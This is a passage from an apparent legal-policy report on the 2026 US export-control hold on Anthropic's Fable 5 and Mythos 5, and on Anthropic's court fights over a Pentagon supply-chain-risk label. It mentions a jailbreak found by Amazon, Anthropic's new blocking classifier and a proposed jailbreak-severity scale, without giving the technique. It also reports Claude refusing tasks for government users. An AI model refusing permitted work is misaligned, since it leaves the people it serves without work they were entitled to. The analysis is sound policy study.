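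The order was also hard to challenge, whatever its merits. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people affected by an agency's decision ask a court whether it was arbitrary or unlawful. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from that act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions, both concerning penalties. A company is entitled to a formal hearing if the government tries to fine it for a violation, but not when the government first imposes the licence requirement, so Anthropic would have had to break the order to get a hearing.

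A court can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them. This narrower review offers little help to a developer whose main complaint is that the government misjudged the evidence, because the department could have been wrong about the jailbreak and still have acted within its powers.

On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had carried out the interagency consultation and given the public notice that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

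### The customer that sued

Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

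Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by any statute that could support it. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. These were the sensible arguments to make because ordinary review was unavailable.

Its account of the harm is harder to accept in full. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* pointed out that Fable 5 had been available for little more than three days. Anthropic's older models also kept working. A company can come to depend on a tool in three days, but it could probably still return to the one it was using the week before.

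The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026. A court may never do so, because courts generally decline to decide disputes about orders that no longer exist. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a company's appeal over a policy of refusing it export licences because the State Department had since ended the policy. Legion could argue that the government might impose the controls again. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Even if Legion won, the cancellation it asked for would not repay anything it lost in June.

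### Who carried the cost

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| Group | What it lost | When access returned |
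|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers, in the US and abroad | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| Listed US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 for defensive work | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 for defensive work | After 26 June; Anthropic was still negotiating wider access on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models, including for their own research | Exempted for Mythos 5 on 26 June; controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June |

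Anthropic lost sales of its best models for more than two weeks while its competitors kept selling theirs. It does not seem to have published a figure for the loss. Customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic probably kept some of the revenue. The larger risk was to its plans to go public. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion, and they now had to consider that the government could take its main product offline in an afternoon.

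Customers had to choose another model and also audit their own systems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every internal tool that might send requests to Fable 5, including software that switches to the newest model automatically. They also had to check whether foreign employees could reach the model indirectly. Companies with only American staff lost access too, although they had done nothing the order prohibited, and nobody had arranged to compensate them.

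The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models they had helped to build. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Zvi. The institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak just beforehand, so the order interrupted outside testing of the disputed safeguards.

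Defenders abroad had the weakest position, since they lost a tool for finding flaws and had no part in the negotiations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The extent of the damage is unknown, because nobody has publicly linked a particular attack to the loss of the models, and an unrepaired flaw may not cause harm for months.

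If the government was right about the danger, third parties bore the risk for the three days Fable 5 was on sale, and taking the model offline protected them from 12 June onward. That benefit is just as hard to measure.

### What Anthropic changed to end it

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a new one. Programmers also get more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

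Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the department had considered inadequate on 12 June.

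Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases". So the government gained a larger role in future launches through a dispute over one bypass, without a new statute.

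Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
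- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain, but it would score high on discoverability because the technique was simple and soon public. The June proposal did not say how to combine the four scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model. It also builds Anthropic's main argument from June into the first criterion, because a jailbreak scores low there whenever another model can do the same thing. That is reasonable for judging a single bypass, but as other models improve over several generations, jailbreaks that unlock more dangerous capabilities could still score low.

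### A hold that ended without a verdict

Because the parties settled, the case does not establish whether the hold was justified. The government can say it got the fix it asked for, while Anthropic can say the fix blocked something harmless. No court or independent body ruled on the dispute. The model's return is poor evidence that the hold was a mistake, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards in the meantime.

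The short duration is also a weak guide to what other developers can expect. Both sides wanted a quick end, and Anthropic could send senior technical staff to Washington within two days and hold daily talks with the government. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) concludes that cooperation may work faster than litigation for companies facing similar orders. That may be true for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, but a small developer without access to cabinet officials might wait much longer under a letter with no expiry date.

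The case is better evidence of how far a hold can spread when a developer cannot sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. If Anthropic builds a working nationality check, a similar order could leave American customers connected and shift nearly all the losses to foreign customers, who have less influence in Washington.

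The June order covered one company, and the government issued it within about a day of a phone call. A default hold would apply to every model whose classification someone disputes, so its effects would depend heavily on what counts as a dispute. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It is probably right that every current model has such jailbreaks. If finding one were enough to trigger a hold, a company could block a competitor's launch with a few days of testing.

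## How do US courts decide who bears the risk until a case is settled?

If Anthropic had challenged the June 2026 order in court, a judge would first have had to decide whether Fable 5 could return while the case continued. US courts often make such interim decisions, and they put the burden on whoever asks them to intervene. A developer under an order must therefore justify suspending the order, while anyone who fears a model that no agency has acted against must justify stopping the model.

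### Stays and preliminary injunctions

A stay suspends the effect of a decision while a court reviews it. A preliminary injunction orders someone, before the final judgment, to do something or to stop. The leading case on stays is the Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken faced deportation and asked to remain in the country while a court reviewed his case. The government argued that he needed "clear and convincing evidence" that his removal was unlawful, the standard Congress had set for injunctions. The Court disagreed and applied the ordinary test for stays, because Nken was asking only to suspend the officials' authority to deport him.

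The Court also described the status quo as the situation before the removal order. On that reading, the status quo for a recalled model is the situation before the recall, when people were using it, which helps the developer.

The difference between the two remedies could decide a dispute about a new model. If an agency bans the model, suspending the ban leaves the developer free to release it. But if a statute forbids any release without a licence and the agency refuses one, suspending the refusal still leaves the developer without a licence. The developer would need an injunction ordering the agency to act, which is harder to get.

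Neither remedy is automatic. In deciding on a stay, a court considers:

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
- whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment cannot undo, without the stay;
- whether the stay would substantially injure the other parties;
- where the public interest lies.

The test for a preliminary injunction, from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), is nearly the same. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of harms is in its favour, and that the injunction serves the public interest. *Nken* treats likely success and irreparable harm as the most critical factors.

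### What counts as a likely win

The applicant doesn't have to prove its case in advance. *An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* quotes an appeals court ruling that judges "need not predict the eventual outcome on the merits with absolute assurance". But under *Nken*, a "better than negligible" chance of success is not enough.

A developer's chances in court depend on whether it is arguing about law or about technical facts. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerned President Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. A district judge kept her in office while the case continued, and the Supreme Court refused to stay that order. The Court interpreted the statute for itself and concluded that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, so it did not have to decide whether she had committed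 fraud.

A developer could likewise argue that an agency skipped a required step, and the judge would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. But Cook's right to respond came from a statute that gave her a fixed term and allowed removal only for cause. Anthropic had no such right when the June letter arrived.

Judges defer much more to agencies on technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court wrote that courts should generally defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency's judgment about whether a model would significantly help a novice build a weapon is that kind of prediction. Under ordinary review, the agency must still explain its reasoning.

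A developer can also lose by suing too early. In *Trump v. California* (2026), states challenged a presidential order telling federal agencies to prepare new election measures. The Supreme Court let the agencies continue because the order did not yet require anything of the states, and money the states had spent on preparing did not count as an injury. The Postal Service then issued a final rule. In *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026), three weeks after its first ruling, the Court left an injunction against that rule in force. A developer would probably also have to wait for an actual classification, even if an agency had announced that one was coming.

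An internal agency appeal may cause further delay. Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* describes a dispute over advertising rates in which the Supreme Court suspended an appeals court's ruling. The Court indicated that the appeals court may have lacked jurisdiction because a request for review was still pending at the Federal Communications Commission.

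### Harm that a later judgment cannot repair

In *Winter*, environmental groups sued the US Navy over its use of sonar in training off southern California. An appeals court calculated from the Navy's figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. It upheld restrictions on the sonar under a rule that required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, holding that the harm must be likely.

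This standard is hard to meet for anyone trying to stop the release of a frontier model. Suppose the evidence points to a 3 percent chance that the model will enable a serious attack before the case ends. That would alarm most people, but a judge could hardly call the attack likely. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they themselves face the injury, which the unknown future victims of an attack can't do. Unless an agency acts, third parties therefore bear most of the risk of a rare disaster.

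A developer's losses are easier to predict but mostly financial. Courts usually consider financial losses repairable because the losing side can pay later. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made an exception for losses that threaten a business's existence. That may be why Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, called its harm "existential".

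A company can also argue that its loss is irreparable because it can't recover money from the government, although courts differ on how much weight to give this. The timing of a loss can also make it irreparable. The Desk (2026) reported that the Supreme Court found likely irreparable harm in the advertising dispute because Republican committees would have to spend more during the last weeks before the midterm elections. A developer has a similar argument if its model will be at the frontier for only a few months, since a later judgment can't restore that time.

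### When the government speaks for the public

The Supreme Court said in *Nken* that when someone asks for a stay against the government, the public interest and the harm to the opposing party merge into one factor. The government is supposed to represent the public, so weighing them separately would largely count the same interest twice. But the public can have interests on both sides. The Court recognised a public interest in carrying out removal orders promptly and another in not deporting people wrongly.

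The same is true of a disputed model, which can help both attackers and defenders. Officials will describe the danger in detail. The developer will probably have to present evidence of the benefit, ideally from the defenders.

*Winter* shows how strongly a security claim can influence this part of the test. The Court assumed that the plaintiffs might have shown irreparable harm and still ruled for the Navy. Senior officers had stated that two of the restrictions would prevent realistic training. One of these required the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The appeals court called the officers' predictions speculative because the Navy had never trained under such rules. The Supreme Court replied that new restrictions are almost always untested, and accepted the officers' judgment. It added that military interests do not always prevail.

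Recent interim orders may have strengthened the government's position. *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* (Yaradi, 2026) criticises the idea that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever a court blocks one of its policies. The Supreme Court expanded on this idea in *Trump v. CASA*, its 2025 decision on injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. Yaradi counts 25 emergency decisions on the Trump administration's actions that year, 20 of them won by the government, and argues that the Court often gave harm to the government more attention than harm to the other side.

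The administration's success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. A post on SCOTUSblog points out that the administration takes only a small share of its losses to the Supreme Court and picks cases it expects to win. It still loses some of those, as in December 2025, when the Court denied a stay in a case brought by immigration judges because the government had not yet shown irreparable harm. Baude (2025), in *Margolin and Irreparable Harm*, found the denial notable after the government's earlier successes.

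In *Trump v. California*, the Supreme Court counted interference with the executive branch's internal work as irreparable harm. It saw little harm to the states because the presidential order demanded nothing of them. An order to withdraw a model would bind a company directly and cut off its customers' access, so a court could not dismiss their losses for the same reason.

### Can severe harm make up for a weaker case?

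Some courts use a sliding scale, in which a strong showing on one part of the test makes up for a weaker showing on another. The best-known version comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). The US Forest Service had declared an emergency so that logging in a burned forest could start without the usual administrative appeal, and an environmental group sued.

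The court held that the group could get an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the project's legality, even if it had not shown that it would probably win. But the balance of harms had to tip sharply in the group's favour, and the group had to show that irreparable harm was likely and that an injunction served the public interest.

The argument for this approach is that judges know little at the beginning of a case. A judge may be unable to tell whether a developer has a 40 or a 60 percent chance of winning, so a strict cutoff can make the outcome depend on a guess. It seems more sensible to consider how much each side stands to lose, and some judges have written this comparison as a formula. The objection is that a party that will probably lose can restrain its opponent for months or years. Feldman (2011), a lawyer at Holland & Hart, saw *Cottrell* as an example of the Ninth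 Circuit's "penchant for following its own path" after *Winter*.

In *Starbucks v. McKinney*, the National Labor Relations Board sought an injunction to reinstate workers whom Starbucks had dismissed during a union campaign. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional, Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* (2024) explains that some appeals courts had been using a less demanding two-part test for the Board. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the Board must meet the same standard as any other litigant, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024). An AI regulator that had to ask a court to block a release would presumably face that standard too, unless Congress provided otherwise. A regulator with power to issue its own order could avoid that standard and leave the developer to sue.

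*Starbucks* did not directly decide whether the sliding scale is lawful. In March, the Ninth Circuit (2026) still described "serious questions" as an alternative to likely success. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, had already abandoned its flexible test after *Winter*. A developer based in San Francisco may therefore find it easier to get a preliminary injunction than one based in Virginia.

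The developer may lose that advantage on appeal. The Supreme Court's 2026 decisions treat likely success as a requirement for a stay from the Court, and in *Cook* the Court ended its analysis once the government had failed to show that it was likely to succeed. If a developer wins an injunction with a case that is serious but not shown to be likely to succeed, the government may be able to show that it will probably win the appeal. The presumption of harm to the government would then help it get a stay.

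### Section 705 and the first few days

A company challenging most agency decisions can seek temporary relief under section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency can postpone its own action during judicial review if "justice so requires". A court can also postpone the action's effective date or "preserve status or rights", as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Courts generally apply the same four-part test.

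Courts have sometimes suspended entire regulations before deciding whether they were lawful. *The Bonfire of the Equities* (2024) warns that anyone involved in environmental policy must now expect the Supreme Court to block major rules soon after publication. Section 705 also lets courts attach conditions to a suspension, which would be useful in a dispute about a model. For example, a judge could restore access for vetted customers but forbid the developer to publish the weights.

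Anthropic could not have used section 705 in June 2026, however, because export controls are exempt from it. It could still have argued that officials exceeded their powers, but the Supreme Court has called such a claim a "Hail Mary pass". Justice Alito repeated the phrase in his dissent in the Court's Postal Service case.

Courts need time to consider a request for a stay, so they sometimes issue an administrative stay, which suspends a ruling while the judges read the arguments. In August 2026 Chief Justice Roberts issued a one-sentence administrative stay of an injunction against above-ground construction of a new White House ballroom, which allowed construction to continue. Vladeck (2026), in *Irreparable Harm, "Administrative" Stays, and the White House Ballroom*, criticised the Court for having no apparent standards for these orders.

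A building can become harder to undo after a few days of construction, but a developer can publish a model's weights in minutes. If a court briefly suspended a ban on an open-weight release without adding conditions, the developer could publish the weights before the court decided the case, and the decision might then have little effect.

Federal law requires courts to expedite requests for preliminary injunctions, and a judge may combine the hearing with the trial. The time courts take still varies widely. The Postal Service issued its rule in late August 2026, and the Supreme Court ruled on the stay by 14 September. Cook's case took ten months from her attempted removal to the Court's interim decision, long enough for newer models to overtake a leading AI model.

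### Who pays for a mistaken order?

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that obtains a preliminary injunction to provide security, usually a bond, to cover the restrained party's costs and damages if the injunction was wrongly granted. If a rival company persuades a court to block a developer's release and then loses the case, the developer can claim on the bond, normally only up to the bond's amount. If the judge required no bond, the developer generally can't recover damages for the injunction. Judges often set low bonds when the plaintiff is a public-interest group.

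The federal government does not have to provide security for an injunction. When an agency acts through its own order, there is no injunction, so there is no bond to claim against.

A company wrongly restrained by an agency has few other ways to recover its losses. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel unlawful decisions but does not authorise money damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits for damages, but not over officials' policy judgments. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a temporary restriction rarely qualifies. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking.

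Small companies can sometimes recover legal fees if the government's position was not substantially justified. The usual limits are 500 employees and a net worth of $7 million, so Legion LegalTech might qualify, but Anthropic would not.

People put at risk by a wrongful release are no better protected. An injunction bond compensates the restrained party, so it would not pay a hospital attacked with a model that a court had allowed back on the market. The hospital would have to sue the attacker or the developer separately.

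### The promise that deported people could return

In *Nken*, the Court also relied on a factual claim that turned out to be misleading. It reasoned that deportation alone was not irreparable harm because people who later won their cases could return and regain their immigration status. It cited the government's brief, which had described helping them do so as its "policy and practice".

In April 2012, after a judge ordered the disclosure of internal emails, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government in the Supreme Court, corrected its assurance about returning deported people. The assurance had been based on messages between officials, and the government had no established procedure for returns. It handled them case by case, people had to pay for their own travel, and officials could again detain those who had been in detention before. The office still maintained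 that return could be effective relief, but it was no longer confident that the process had worked as consistently as its brief implied.

Morawetz's *Convenient Facts* (2013) was harsher and found that the statement matched neither the emails nor actual practice. Meanwhile, lower courts had relied on this part of *Nken* when considering requests for stays. The Los Angeles Times' *Immigration, deportation* (2012) described David Gerbier, whom the government deported to Haiti in 2002. He later won his appeal but could not return for eight years.

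Although the government adopted a written return policy in 2012, a report from NYU Law found that obstacles continued through 2014. Immigrant advocates asked the Supreme Court to amend its opinion, according to the National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder*, but the passage remains.

Courts should examine claims about AI models just as carefully. A government may say a hold does no lasting harm because it can lift the order at any time. In June 2026 the government restored public access within three weeks, but some foreign security partners were still waiting when it lifted the controls. A developer may say it can switch off a dangerous model. It can do that for a model on its own servers, but switching off the model doesn't take back an exploit a user has already obtained.

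Before accepting either promise, a judge could ask who would reverse the decision and how long that would take. A written procedure would help, as would evidence that it had worked before.

### An unreleased model and a recalled one

Suppose an agency lawfully bans a model before release, and the developer asks for a stay. Because no customers depend on the model yet, the agency can argue that a delay would do less harm than a release that might cause permanent damage. It could also cite a remark in *Winter* that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, so its use was not a new activity "with completely unknown effects on the environment". A new model has no such history. The comparison is imperfect because the remark concerned environmental law. Still, a judge would probably keep the ban in place and speed up the case unless the agency had made a clear legal mistake.

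A developer whose model the government has recalled has stronger evidence, because it can show which customers lost service and what the model did while it was available. Several months of use without serious incidents would help, though Fable 5 was in use for only about three days. The judge could also restore part of the service with added safeguards.

Deference to the agency would therefore matter most in the recall case, where much of the other evidence favours the developer. It would most affect the balance of harms, because the judge would have to compare known business losses with an official prediction about future attacks. It should matter much less when the judge decides what the statute means or whether the agency followed the required procedure.

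Navy officers gave specific reasons that the justices could read, but the June 2026 letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In court, the government would probably have explained why, perhaps in classified evidence that the developer could not see. The judge would then have had to decide how much to trust a prediction that the developer had little chance to challenge.

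## How have courts treated technology companies that contest an official risk label?

No court appears to have decided whether a frontier model crossed a capability threshold, but courts have ruled on other official labels. Anthropic contested a Pentagon label in two courts in 2026, and they reached opposite results. In the EU, ByteDance and Amazon asked judges to suspend designations that were based on numerical thresholds, similar to the training compute threshold that triggers a presumption under the AI Act.

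### A label based on trust

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop them.

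That afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in two letters dated 3 March, each under a different statute. The government had never applied this label to an American company.

The label came out of a contract dispute and did not depend on a capability threshold. The Department objected that it could not trust the supplier. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before the deadline, and the Department would presumably have raised the same objection to a much weaker model sold on the same terms.

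The Department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only reason specific to Anthropic.

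The judges therefore never had to weigh test results or estimate what an attacker could do with Claude, and the public could use it throughout. But before the judges knew whether a security label was lawful, they had to decide whether it should apply.

### Two interim rulings in two weeks

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, by statute, only the D.C. Circuit could review the letter issued under section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code. It challenged the other letter, issued under section 3252 of title 10, in a federal trial court in San Francisco, along with the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

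Lin ruled first, on 26 March, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She found it likely that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a chance to respond, and had misapplied the statute. She also found irreparable harm, writing that the measures "would cripple Anthropic", and counted the damage to open discussion of AI safety as a harm to the public.

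Her injunction blocked all three measures and restored the situation that existed before the announcements of 27 February. It did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. This limited the burden on the government, which appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

Thirteen days later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other letter. They did not decide whether Anthropic was likely to win. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found little precedent to help answer them. They relied on the balance of harms, one of the *Nken* factors, which they thought weighed against Anthropic however strong its legal case was.

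The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. But they thought those losses were mainly financial and fairly limited. Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and there was some evidence that the dispute had attracted new ones. They also saw no sign that Anthropic had become more reluctant to speak.

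On the other side, the judges wrote that a stay would force the military to "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during an active conflict. The Department relied on Anthropic for updates to Claude, and the two had recently disagreed about what the existing terms allowed. In those circumstances, the judges were unwilling to override the Department's view of its own security needs.

One weakness in this reasoning is that Hegseth had himself directed Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months, and the Department gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its request for a stay. The military planned to keep using Claude for much of the time a stay would have covered. The judges could perhaps also have suspended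 the label while leaving the Department free to stop buying, as Lin had done.

The D.C. Circuit fairly described the harm as contained, but it was contained partly because of Lin's injunction. The Department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the injunction still blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Without the injunction, the court would have had to consider a much larger loss.

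The court did agree to speed up the case and heard argument on 19 May, less than six weeks later. It did not rule on the government's claim that the statute gave the court no power to grant a stay. If Congress wrote such a limit into an AI law, a developer with a strong case could still be denied interim relief.

### Opposite final rulings

The Department reaffirmed the label on 3 June. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision and asked the D.C. Circuit to combine it with the first.

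In California, Lin granted summary judgment on 27 August, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed its claims against several agencies.

By then the government had changed its account of the danger. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found this implausible too, partly because the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. She also cited an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the label, in which he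 wrote about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Lin refused the government's request to delay the final order by seven days, relying in part on what had happened under her interim injunction. She noted that officials had complied with it for more than five months without identifying any harm from it.

In its final opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit instead ruled for the Department, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. After the disagreement over the overseas operation, he wrote, the Department could not be sure that Claude would perform as needed.

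Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

The statutes explain part of the difference:

| | Section 3252, in California | Section 4713, in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
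| What officials must do first | Consult procurement officials, make written findings and notify Congress | Make written findings, give the company notice and hear its response, unless an urgent security interest justifies doing so later |
| Where the company sues | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

An American company that openly refuses two uses of its product does not look much like an adversary planning sabotage. It is easier to argue that the company might manipulate the product, since Anthropic admits training Claude to refuse some tasks. Both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but Lin found no record of which alternatives the Department had considered.

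But wording cannot explain the whole split, because both courts also ruled on Anthropic's constitutional claims. Katsas concluded that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. Lin concluded that the Department was punishing the company for criticising the government in public. The officials' own announcements supported this, including Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance". Lin also found that when Claude refused a request at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic then worked promptly to fix the problem.

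The courts also disagreed about timing. Katsas found it enough that the Department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then let the company contest it. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, because the government had shown no urgency. A developer facing a sudden hold would have the same argument, but an agency with new evidence of a dangerous jailbreak could make a much better case for acting first.

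The courts also weighed different harms. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one exclusion and treated the constitutional claims as mostly about lost contracts. Lin was also reviewing the wider bans. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that all the measures together could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a violation of constitutional rights is irreparable harm in itself.

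The majority's position could affect many AI developers besides Anthropic. At the hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions fit every frontier model. If unpredictability and a lack of trust are enough to justify the label, the Department could apply it to almost any AI developer it had a dispute with.

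The California victory is also a limited guide for other developers. Anthropic benefited because officials announced their decision on social media and compiled their reasons afterwards. A judge would find much less fault with an agency that had tested a model, recorded the results and sent the developer a measured letter.

### The appeals, and a label that survives a win

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court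 had reversed rulings for the executive branch, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment. The government's earlier appeal, against her preliminary injunction, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

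Winning a case does not always remove a label. Lin cancelled the label in her case, but contrasted that case with the D.C. Circuit's 2026 decision on Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that was challenging its designation. The D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors, so it sent the matter back to the government and left the designation in force. A court deciding whether to cancel considers how serious the errors were and how disruptive cancellation would be. A developer that proves an agency skipped a step may therefore stay under a hold while the agency completes it.

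### Interim relief in the EU

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, suing over an EU decision does not suspend it. The court can suspend the decision if it thinks the circumstances require this, and Article 279 lets it order other interim measures. The president of the General Court, which hears most company challenges to Commission decisions first, normally rules on these requests. The company has to show:

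- a prima facie case, meaning at least one argument that the judge cannot dismiss on a first look;
- urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment;
- a balance of interests in its favour.

The legal part of the EU test is easier to meet than its American counterpart, because raising a difficult legal question may be enough even if the company will probably lose. Many requests fail because the company cannot show urgency. EU judges usually regard financial loss as repairable, unless it threatens the company's survival or would irreversibly change its market position.

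Suspending a decision would also do little for a developer contesting the AI Act's compute presumption, because the developer's duties come from the Act itself. The developer would probably have to ask for a positive order under Article 279 TFEU.

### ByteDance and the gatekeeper label

The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds that include a market value of at least €75 billion and 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper in September 2023 because of TikTok. ByteDance sued in November and asked the court to suspend the designation.

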